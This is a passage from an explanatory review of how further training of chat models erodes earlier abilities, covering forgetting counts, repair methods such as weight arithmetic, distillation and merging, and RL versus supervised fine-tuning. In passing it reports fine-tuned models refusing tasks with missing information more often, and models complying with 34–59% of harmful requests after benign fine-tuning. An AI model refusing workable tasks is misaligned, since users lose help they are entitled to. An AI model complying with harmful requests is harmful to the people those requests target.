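Average scores can hide a lot of forgetting. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training may have kept the same 60 answers, or it may have lost 10 and gained 10 others. The new answers don't help a user who needs one of the lost ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore checked every question in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and counted separately the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

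Guessing complicates the count. A model that doesn't know an answer may pick the right letter by luck before training and the wrong one afterwards, and that would look like forgetting. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options, it makes one lucky guess for every $k-1$ unlucky ones. With an accuracy of $a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is therefore $(1-a)/(k-1)$. Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the share of questions that the model gets wrong after training:

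$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1} \times (1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

Take a test with four options on which a model scores 80% before training and 70% after. Its lucky guesses before training make up 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying by 0.30 gives 2.0%, so chance accounts for 2 percentage points of the losses. If the model went from right to wrong on 10% of the questions, the corrected figure for forgetting is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this case, which doesn't match its own formula.)

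The correction may be too small, because it assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other correct answer to be wrong after training. A model that had to guess before training will often have to guess again afterwards, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. In that case, chance would account for 5 points instead of 2, and true forgetting would be lower than the study reports.

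The table gives the corrected results for some of the models, as percentages of all the questions. The last column gives the losses divided by Harmon and colleagues' estimate of what the model really knew beforehand.

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% | 9% |
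| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% | 20% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% | 7% |
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4% | 5.1% | 9% |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Large-scale reasoning training on mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% | 53% |

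Harmon and colleagues describe the losses from instruction tuning as low to moderate, and the models gained slightly more answers than they lost. The balance differed greatly between subjects. The instruction-tuned Llama lost 7.3% and gained 19.3% in mathematics, but lost 25.3% and gained 3.9% in the category they call culture. That category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general.

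Domain continued pretraining (continued pretraining on text from one field) also caused only low to moderate forgetting. The same 7-billion-weight Qwen model lost 7.6% of the answers after training on code and 8.2% after instruction tuning. The two methods differed more clearly in their gains, because training on code did little for other subjects. These results fit poorly with the usual explanation of why developers prefer post-training, since training on code did no more damage to general knowledge on these tests than instruction tuning did. Mathematics text did more damage, although the tests also limited the Qwen mathematics models to much shorter answers than the others.

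The worst result in the table came from a post-trained model, OpenMath2, which lost more than half of its predecessor's knowledge. Two models trained heavily on programming problems lost 14.9% and 17.7% of the answers. OpenThinker2 32B, trained on a broader mixture, lost 2.9% and gained 5.3%. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained all the results, but a broad mixture of training data seemed to help.

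Some of the lost answers were probably still in the models. Some programming models put their answers inside Python code or wrote a number when the test required a letter. The Qwen coder models showed much more forgetting on questions in chat format than on questions preceded by a few worked examples, so part of what they had lost was the ability to follow the instructions. Harmon and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish an answer that no longer exists in the model from one that the prompt no longer brings out.

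Sampling also adds noise, because the models don't always give the same answer twice. Intellect-2, which apparently changed very little in training, lost 1.3% of its answers and gained 1.4%. Roughly that much apparent change can be expected even when training barely alters a model, though smaller models may be less consistent.

Averaging a model's weights from before and after training had worked for Yong Lin and colleagues, but it didn't reliably help here. In one case the averaged model repeated words and often never reached an answer. The sample may also understate how much models usually forget, since developers are more likely to release models that turned out well.

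### Changes in default behaviour

Multiple-choice tests miss much of what users notice. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 benchmarks to measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. It counts any harmful drift in these three areas as forgetting.

Their experiment is close to a company updating an existing assistant. They took seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion weights and post-trained them again on data that was partly legal or medical. They used 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 126,000 for direct preference optimization. The table shows how scores changed after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, relative to the original models.

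| What changed | Llama models | Gemma models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and coding | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Instruction-following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Keeping track over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% | small drop |
| How much of the needed content an answer covers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Attempting a task with missing information | −17.5% | −54.9% | little change |
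| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The largest changes were in default behaviour. The Llama and Gemma models wrote much shorter answers with less formatting and more often refused tasks when some information was missing. Performance in languages other than English also fell sharply in some models, by up to 29.4% in the Llama family.

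A developer could easily miss the loss of one ability when scores on other tests rise. After post-training on the legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

Not every change in the table is damage. A law firm might prefer shorter answers, and declining a task with missing information is sometimes the right response. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that the value of a change depends on how people will use the model. It is harder to defend the drops in how well the model keeps track of a conversation and how much of the needed content its answers cover.

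Direct preference optimization alone caused much less drift than supervised fine-tuning, although it made the Llama models refuse somewhat fewer unsafe requests. When used after supervised fine-tuning, it undid some of the damage. The drop in the Llama models' instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and their answers covered more of the needed content than they had originally.

The legal material doesn't seem to have been the main problem. When the researchers replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3, some abilities suffered less and others more. Averaging the new weights with the old ones reduced the drift, but the models learned less about law. Training a small add-on instead of the whole model had the same trade-off.

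Thede and colleagues used the same untuned settings for every model, so a careful developer could probably do better, especially one that can replay its own earlier training data. The study also didn't test reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. Its results are still a fair warning for a company that fine-tunes another developer's assistant and checks only a few familiar benchmarks.

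### What "largely intact" can mean

Post-training on a varied mixture of data leaves a model's average scores on broad tests largely intact. Most of the instruction-tuned models that Harmon and colleagues tested came out slightly ahead on that measure. But even in the successful cases in their table, the model stopped giving between 7% and 20% of the correct answers it had given before. "Largely intact" is also a poor description of models trained heavily on one subject, and of default behaviour and performance in other languages after some of the updates that Thede and colleagues studied.

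"Intact" might also mean that the information is still in the weights. Laubrock's probes show that a model can contain the information it needs and still answer wrongly, so a different prompt or a little more training may recover some lost answers. That helps developers, but not someone who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer.

Continued pretraining on code did about as little damage to general knowledge as post-training did, so preserving that knowledge is not by itself a strong reason to choose post-training. But the code runs started from base models, which lack the tone, refusals and chat habits that continued pretraining might damage in a deployed model.

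## What happens when a finished chat model is trained on more raw text?

When researchers train a finished chat model directly on raw text, it usually learns the new material but gets worse at following instructions. They can often repair most of this damage, and have sometimes avoided it by training carefully. In nearly all the tests, researchers were trying to add knowledge, so the changes in behaviour were side effects.

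### A chat model trained on news

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test at Samsung Research, described in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They collected about two million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024, recent enough to be new to the models. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, on up to 1 billion tokens of this text with the ordinary next-token loss.

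The strictest IFEval measure reported is the share of prompts for which the model obeys every instruction. This share fell from 35.3% to 29.2% after 100 million tokens, 26.8% after 500 million and 22.6% after 1 billion, so nearly half of the loss came in the first tenth of the training. The model's score rose from 63.8% to 65.5% on the knowledge test MMLU but fell from 39.7% to 35.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more reasoning.

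The starting score of 35.3% is suspiciously low. A later paper, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), reports 85.3% on IFEval for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Jindal and colleagues got only 54.8% for the same model with their most lenient scoring, although both teams got 15.6% for its base model. Padmanabhan and colleagues used each model's chat format, including its turn markers. Jindal and colleagues don't mention using it, and omitting the markers would probably lower a chat model's score. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but later tests that used the chat format also showed large drops.

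### Adding chat behaviour back by arithmetic

Jindal and colleagues also found a way to add the news without losing the chat behaviour. They trained the base model on the same articles, then added the difference between the original chat model's weights and the original base model's weights. They call this difference the instruction residual:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base+news}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

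Here is the calculation for an imaginary model with only three weights.

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| Base model | (1.0, 2.0, 3.0) |
| Chat model | (1.2, 1.5, 3.0) |
| Difference (chat minus base) | (0.2, −0.5, 0.0) |
| Base model after training on news | (1.1, 2.0, 3.4) |
| News-trained base model plus the difference | (1.3, 1.5, 3.4) |

The last row contains both the change from post-training and the change from training on the news. The calculation needs no further training and almost no compute. It isn't guaranteed to work, because weights act together and a change that helps one model could harm another. It probably works here because both changes started from the same base model and were fairly small.

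| Test | Original chat model | Chat model trained on 1 billion tokens of news | Base model trained on the same news, plus the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K, lenient | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, strict | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 |

The combined model did as well as the original or better on the first three tests. It did worse only on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, when answers had to be in the required format. It still got 73.2% with lenient scoring, so it could do the mathematics but often put the answer in the wrong format. Training on news had also lowered the base model's strict score, from 49.2% to 39.0%, and adding the difference didn't fully reverse that drop.

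A difference taken from one model can sometimes improve a related one. With Llama 3.1's difference added, the Llama 3 base model scored 37.5% on strict IFEval, slightly above the 35.3% of Llama 3's own chat model. The method worked less well on Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights. Adding Qwen2's difference raised the Qwen2.5 base model's score only from 17.7% to 18.9%, below the 22.0% of Qwen2.5's own chat model.

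Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, had already used the same arithmetic to adapt Llama 2 13B to Traditional Chinese with 3.1 billion tokens of text. They compared it with training the chat model directly on the Chinese text, and fine-tuned both versions on Chinese instructions. GPT-4 rated answers from the version with the added difference 7.4 out of 10, and answers from the directly trained version 6.5. In another Chinese model, which had no instruction training, adding only half the difference cut the rating from 7.1 to 4.6.

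Researchers still use versions of this idea. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) describes one for Portuguese reports on well drilling. The method uses LoRA to freeze the base model's weights and train a small add-on, then attaches the add-on to the chat model.

### Teaching a model about one company

*On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an attempt to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. The company started from the chat model Qwen3-8B instead of the corresponding base model. It measured knowledge with questions about the documents and chat behaviour with IFEval.

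| Training | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge score and nearly halved its IFEval score. Thinking Machines mixed in chat data to limit the damage. It didn't have Qwen's original training data, so it took prompts from Tülu 3's public collection and had Qwen3-8B answer them. These answers preserved chat behaviour better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, probably because they were closer to how the model already responded.

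The 30% share of chat data prevented most of the loss in instruction-following, but it also reduced what the model learned about the company. No mixture kept the original IFEval score. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of the run recovered only a little of the score. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost some of its instruction-following.

### Restoring the lost behaviour by distillation

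Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the student was the model that Thinking Machines had trained on the mixture, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. The method is on-policy and works as follows:

1. The student writes several replies to each of a batch of Tülu 3 prompts, none of which concern the company.
2. The teacher reads each reply and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. It doesn't write a reply of its own.
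3. The software scores every token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. A training step makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new replies, and the cycle repeats.

The score for token $x_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks for an answer entirely in lower case. The student begins its reply with "The". It gave that token a probability of 0.60, while the teacher gives it 0.05. The score is ln(0.05/0.60), or −2.48, so training makes the capital letter less likely. In another reply the student begins with "the", which it gave a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives 0.50. That token scores +1.61, so training makes it more likely.

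On average, the score is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher. Classic reinforcement learning uses a KL penalty alongside the reward, but here reducing the divergence is the whole objective, which pulls the student back towards the original chat model. Each token gets its own score, so the student learns much more from a reply than it would from a single score at the end.

Distillation raised the IFEval score from 79% to 83%, 2 points below the original model's score. The model kept its knowledge of the company, presumably because none of the prompts asked about it, so the teacher's lack of that knowledge didn't affect the training. The knowledge score rose from 36% to 41%. Thinking Machines attributes this to better chat skills. If this is right, the model had already learned some facts that it wasn't using in its answers.

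Fine-tuning a model on a saved set of its own replies would be a simpler remedy, but when Thinking Machines tried this with Qwen3-32B, the IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that the decline starts with chance differences between batches. If a model opens 60% of its replies with "Certainly", a small batch might contain 70%, and training on it moves the model slightly towards 70%. The saved replies then come from an earlier version of the model, and the errors can build up. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student keeps writing new replies and a fixed teacher keeps correcting it.

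Thinking Machines doesn't say how many tokens its documents contained. Its experiment shows that distillation can restore one small model's ability to follow instructions when compliance can be checked automatically. IFEval was the only reported measure of chat behaviour, so it's unclear whether the assistant's tone or refusals also returned to normal.

### How much damage is avoidable

Padmanabhan and colleagues took four chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and trained them on either 5,000 invented news passages that contradicted the models' existing knowledge or 3,226 biomedical documents. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct after training on the news passages. The second column uses the learning rate at which the model learned the most, and the third uses one chosen to limit the damage.

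| Test | Original chat model | Best rate for learning | Rate chosen to limit damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the news | 15.5 | 40.9 | 36.3 |
| IFEval | 80.7 | 65.8 | 76.7 |
| Mathematics | 49.9 | 24.5 | 45.2 |
| Programming | 78.7 | 69.5 | 81.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.9 | 38.3 | 42.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.3 | 28.4 | 31.8 |

The model could therefore keep about four fifths of its gain on the news questions while losing 4 points on IFEval instead of 15. The losses under the better setting may be a little larger than measured, because Padmanabhan and colleagues chose that setting using the same tests of instruction-following, mathematics and programming.

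In some runs, instruction-following did not measurably decline even without this precaution. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 85.3% on IFEval both before and after training on the biomedical documents, but fell to 68.1% after training on the news. Qwen3-8B rose from 85.5% to 87.9% after the biomedical training, while its score on biomedical questions rose from 75.5% to 88.7%. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the biomedical text differed less from what the models already knew. Both models were also trained on that text at a lower learning rate, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

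The largest losses were in instruction-following, mathematics and programming, the areas that post-training had improved most. Across the seven general tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three of the models and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 56.5 to 47.4, and training on the unrelated news reversed most of that drop, raising the score to 53.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on documents moves a chat model back towards its base model. Seven tests are a small sample, but this would also explain why Jindal and colleagues saw instruction-following fall while MMLU scores held up.

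### When the base model is unavailable

A developer usually has its own base models, but a customer adapting someone else's assistant may not have the base version. Some companies release only the chat version, partly because a model without post-training may be less safe. Microsoft did this with Phi-4. Without the base model, the customer can't calculate the instruction residual, which requires the original weights of both the base and chat models. Thinking Machines' distillation method needs only a copy of the chat model from before the additional training.

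Padmanabhan and colleagues propose another method for this situation, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), which uses distillation to teach the new facts themselves. The teacher and student start as identical copies of the chat model, but only the student is trained. For a sentence picked from a document, the teacher receives the sentence and all the text before it, while the student receives only the sentence. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

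Suppose a passage reads, "Ana Ruiz became mayor of Elmford in March. Ruiz's first act as mayor was to reopen the library." With the first sentence in its context, the teacher might give "mayor" a probability of 70% after "Ruiz's first act as". The student, without that sentence, might give it 5%. To match the teacher, the student has to store the connection between Ruiz and the job in its weights. Where the earlier text doesn't affect the prediction, the two models already predict the same thing, so training changes little.

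After training on the invented news with DiSC, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 44.2% on the new facts, higher than the 40.9% it reached with unrestricted training. It scored 77.7% on IFEval, but its mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 44.3%, so DiSC only partly prevented the damage. When Padmanabhan and colleagues capped the damage each method could do, all four models learned the most with DiSC.

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer form of self-distillation that combines on-policy and off-policy training token by token. The method nearly matched fully on-policy distillation on three tests of new knowledge and skills while training on 38% to 69% fewer tokens. In a separate test of forgetting, it preserved more general ability than any other method compared.

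A different approach is to turn the raw text into conversations. In *Effective Domain Adaptation of Instruction-Tuned LLMs for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks*, Zhang, Mai and Flek wrote prompts for filling in a missing word or phrase, and for turning a sentence into a list of facts and back. They trained only on the responses, as in supervised fine-tuning, so the model stayed in its usual chat format.

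On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented news articles, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's score rose modestly, from 34.7 to 36.8 with the fact lists and to 35.6 with missing phrases. Training on missing single words cut its score on another question-answering test, SQuAD, from 76.5 to 40.4, while training on missing phrases barely changed it, at 76.6. Each figure comes from one run. Zhang, Mai and Flek didn't compare these methods with ordinary training on raw text or test instruction-following directly, so the study doesn't establish that the conversational format protects chat behaviour. They developed the approach further in *IKnow* (2025).

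### Larger models and longer runs

The largest test was at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of two finished chat models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B. The first has about 50 times as many weights as the 8-billion-weight models in the earlier studies. The training used 200 billion tokens, 200 times as many as Jindal and colleagues' longest run.

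To prevent damage from the start, Chen and colleagues limited selected company documents to about a third of the training text. Another third was synthetic text based on those documents, and the rest was general material included as replay. Training still disproportionately weakened the abilities the models had gained in post-training. It also weakened their handling of long documents, though later stages largely restored it.

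In these experiments, LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs each reduced the damage, but also reduced how much the model learned about law and other target subjects. After the same post-training, none of these models did better than one that had skipped continued pretraining, either in the target subjects or in general ability.

What worked was to train hard and then average the result with the chat model from before the training:

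$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

If a weight was 1.0 before training and 2.0 afterwards, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 gives 1.3. The best results came from training strongly and then keeping relatively little of the change in the merge. After post-training, these models beat the model without continued pretraining in both the target subjects and general ability. This method doesn't need the original base model either. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) describes a similar repair, in which the developers merged a further-trained 70-billion-weight model back into the chat version.

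Padmanabhan and colleagues had much more success with a lower learning rate, but their models had only a few thousand documents to learn. A low learning rate may be enough to teach a small set of facts but not a large professional field. Chen and colleagues also judged success differently, comparing their models after further post-training.

*Thomson* confirms that larger models are damaged too, but it doesn't show whether they are damaged less, because it reports standardised averages for this stage and gives no IFEval scores from immediately before and after the raw text. The small studies can't answer that question either. In Jindal and colleagues' longest run, IFEval was still falling at 1 billion tokens, so their results don't show where the losses would stop. Repairs that work after such short runs may also be less effective after longer ones, when the weights have changed more. The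 models in public use are often larger and have had more post-training, which could make their behaviour harder to disrupt or could mean that more trained behaviour is lost.

### Refusals and tone

There is much less evidence on refusals and tone. Huang and colleagues came closest to measuring either. They gave their models about 2,200 unfinished Chinese passages, more than half of them chosen because they were highly toxic, and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1.

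| Model | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Base model trained on Chinese text | 0.16 |
| Chat model trained on Chinese text | 0.11 |
| Base model trained on Chinese text, plus the chat difference | 0.07 |

Training the chat model directly on raw text gave more toxic results than training the base model and then adding the weight difference between the original chat and base models. This suggests that the raw text had weakened some of the chat model's restraint. But Huang and colleagues don't give a score for the original chat model, which might already have done worse in Chinese. The test also measured how models continue toxic passages, which is different from how they answer harmful requests.

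Most other evidence on refusals comes from training on harmless instructions and answers. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, but with 0.3% after training on school mathematics. In both cases, a simple classifier using the model's activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The model had kept the information it needed to refuse, but after the Alpaca training it often failed to act on it.

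Even training on the same dataset can give very different results. That study found 1.4% harmful compliance after one run on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the same Llama model on MedQA cut its refusal rate to between 62% and 67%. Differences in training settings and safety tests probably account for much of the gap. Results that vary this much for one set of questions and answers are a poor basis for predicting the effect of training on a large body of raw text.

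In tests where people or programs tried to provoke unsafe answers, the finished large Thomson model scored 93.4, compared with 95.9 for the original Qwen model, and the small one scored 89.1, compared with 89.2. The models were tested after the whole process, which included merging and new post-training with safety examples. A developer can therefore end up with a model about as safe as the original, but these scores don't measure how safe the models were straight after training on the raw text.

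None of these studies directly measured whether a chat model became less polite, more long-winded or more likely to flatter after training on raw text. A lower IFEval score doesn't establish that it did, since a model can miss a word limit and still be polite. The researchers also chose their text to teach facts, professional subjects or a language. Their results show that trying to change behaviour by training on raw text risks damaging instruction-following, but they don't show whether documents chosen for their tone could produce the tone a developer wants.

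## Why does further training damage what a model has learned?

Post-training and continued pretraining can both make a model worse at things it could already do, for the same basic reason. A model keeps all its skills in one shared set of weights. Each gradient step changes those weights to lower the loss on the new data, and it doesn't account for the old skills unless the developer adds something that represents them. Researchers call the resulting damage interference, and they disagree about why some training runs cause a lot of it and others almost none.

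### Interference in a model with two weights

An imaginary model has two weights and two inputs, and its output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its one skill is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does perfectly because both weights are 1. The developer now also wants it to output 2 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, where it currently outputs 1. The loss is the squared error and the learning rate is 0.25.

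| Point in training | Weights | New output (should be 2) | New loss | Old output (should be 2) | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After one step | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| After two steps | (1.75, 1) | 1.75 | 0.06 | 2.75 | 0.56 |
| End | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The model can perform both skills, since weights of 2 and 0 would give the right output on both examples. Training on the new example alone doesn't reach those weights because $w_2$ has no effect on that example, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. If the developer also trains on the old example, which is the simplest form of replay, the old loss pushes the weights back whenever the old output drifts from 2, and training settles on 2 and 0.

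In a model of any size, a small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the loss on the old data to roughly

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ describes how the old loss curves around the current weights. A well-trained model sits near a low point of the old loss, so the middle term is small and the last term does most of the damage. That term grows with the square of the change. In the example, moving $w_1$ by 0.5 costs 0.25, and moving it by 1 costs 1.

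The damage therefore depends on how far and in which direction training moves the weights, and on how sharply the old loss curves in that direction. In the example, a lower learning rate would only delay the damage, because every run ends at the same weights. But a large language model has many sets of weights that do equally well on a new task. The learning rate and the choice of training answers can affect which set a run reaches, and so how much the old skills degrade.

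### Learning from the model's own answers

The most influential explanation of why some training runs cause less forgetting is based on where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers (on-policy), while supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers from people or other models (off-policy).

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, in dozens of runs with different settings. For mathematics, the supervised answers came from DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. As the model improved at the new task, its average score on six unrelated tests, including IFEval and MMLU, hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning,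 most steeply after training on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task produced the same trade-off in versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

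$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

A curve fitted to this number accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting between the language-model runs (R² = 0.71). The number would be a convenient warning sign, since a developer could measure it without testing every old ability.

The relationship was much tighter in a toy experiment on images, with an R² of 0.96. A small network first learned to recognise clothes and to label handwritten digits by parity, so any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes.

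This task has many perfect solutions, some much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives each of the five even digits a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. It could become perfect by raising every even digit to 20%, a KL divergence of 0.22 from the starting network, or by always answering "0", a divergence of 1.83. (These figures put the new network first, as the KL penalty does. The other order gives infinity whenever training removes an answer completely, but on this task the penalty's order predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.) Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearby solution because it strengthens correct answers that the network already gives. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network towards whatever answers the labels give, and one set of labels in the experiment marked every even digit as 0.

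If forgetting depends on how close a network stays to its original behaviour, supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen labels should do as well as reinforcement learning. In a toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would make the network perfect with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When they instead used the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning as labels, the two methods gave about equal results. Forgetting in this experiment therefore depended on the answers used for training rather than on the algorithm. Nobody can calculate such ideal answers for open-ended text, so this most direct test of the idea can't be run on language models.

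Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of reinforcement learning that trained the model only on its own correct answers, and the model forgot as little as it did with the full method. With an off-policy method that did penalise wrong answers, the model forgot about as much as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that training on the model's own answers, rather than penalising wrong ones, limits forgetting.

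The theory behind the result is less secure. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the perfect solution closest to the starting model, but they acknowledge that real networks don't meet the proof's conditions. Cheng and colleagues got a different result in their simplified model of reasoning strategies, where, without a KL penalty, only the most likely working strategy survives. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't yet explain why a larger KL divergence on one task should damage others. One clue is that, in the toy experiment, the gradient steps with the largest KL changes tended to point more directly towards a higher loss on the clothes task.

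### A second comparison, with weaker support for KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between the methods in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers for supervised training. The table shows the points gained on the new task and the average points lost on the other tests, where a negative loss is a small improvement.

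| Model and new task | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gained | Reinforcement learning: lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
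| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, judges preferred the original Llama model's replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This fell to 11.6% after supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge and to zero after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, probably because the model had started treating every message as a puzzle. After reinforcement learning on the same tasks, the rates were 41.2% and 42.0%, respectively.

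Removing the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction-following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which lacks GRPO's comparison between responses, learned less but in most cases forgot almost as little. Training on the model's own answers limited forgetting only when the answers were fairly recent. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers saved from the original model still caused severe forgetting, much as Thinking Machines found with saved replies. When the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

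Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which bell curves represent what a model knows. If the simulated model has only one curve, training must move it away from the old knowledge and towards the new task, and reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. If the model has two curves, reinforcement learning can move one and leave the other in place, while supervised fine-tuning takes probability from both. A real language model has learned many different things, so the second case is probably more realistic. But reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting in the simulation when the researchers moved the new task further from anything the model already did.

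Their results give less support to KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between the two was 0.52 (an R² of only about 0.27). It may be weak partly because it pools tasks on which the divergence ranged from 0.4 to more than 1,200. But even within a single task, a smaller divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general knowledge, using its own saved answers produced a smaller divergence than using the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but a bigger loss on the other tests (34.6 points against 28.9).

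### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that much of the forgetting in such comparisons came from the training settings. Developers normally choose the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples behind each gradient step) that give the best score on the new task. Several settings can give almost the same score on that task but differ greatly in how they affect the model's other abilities.

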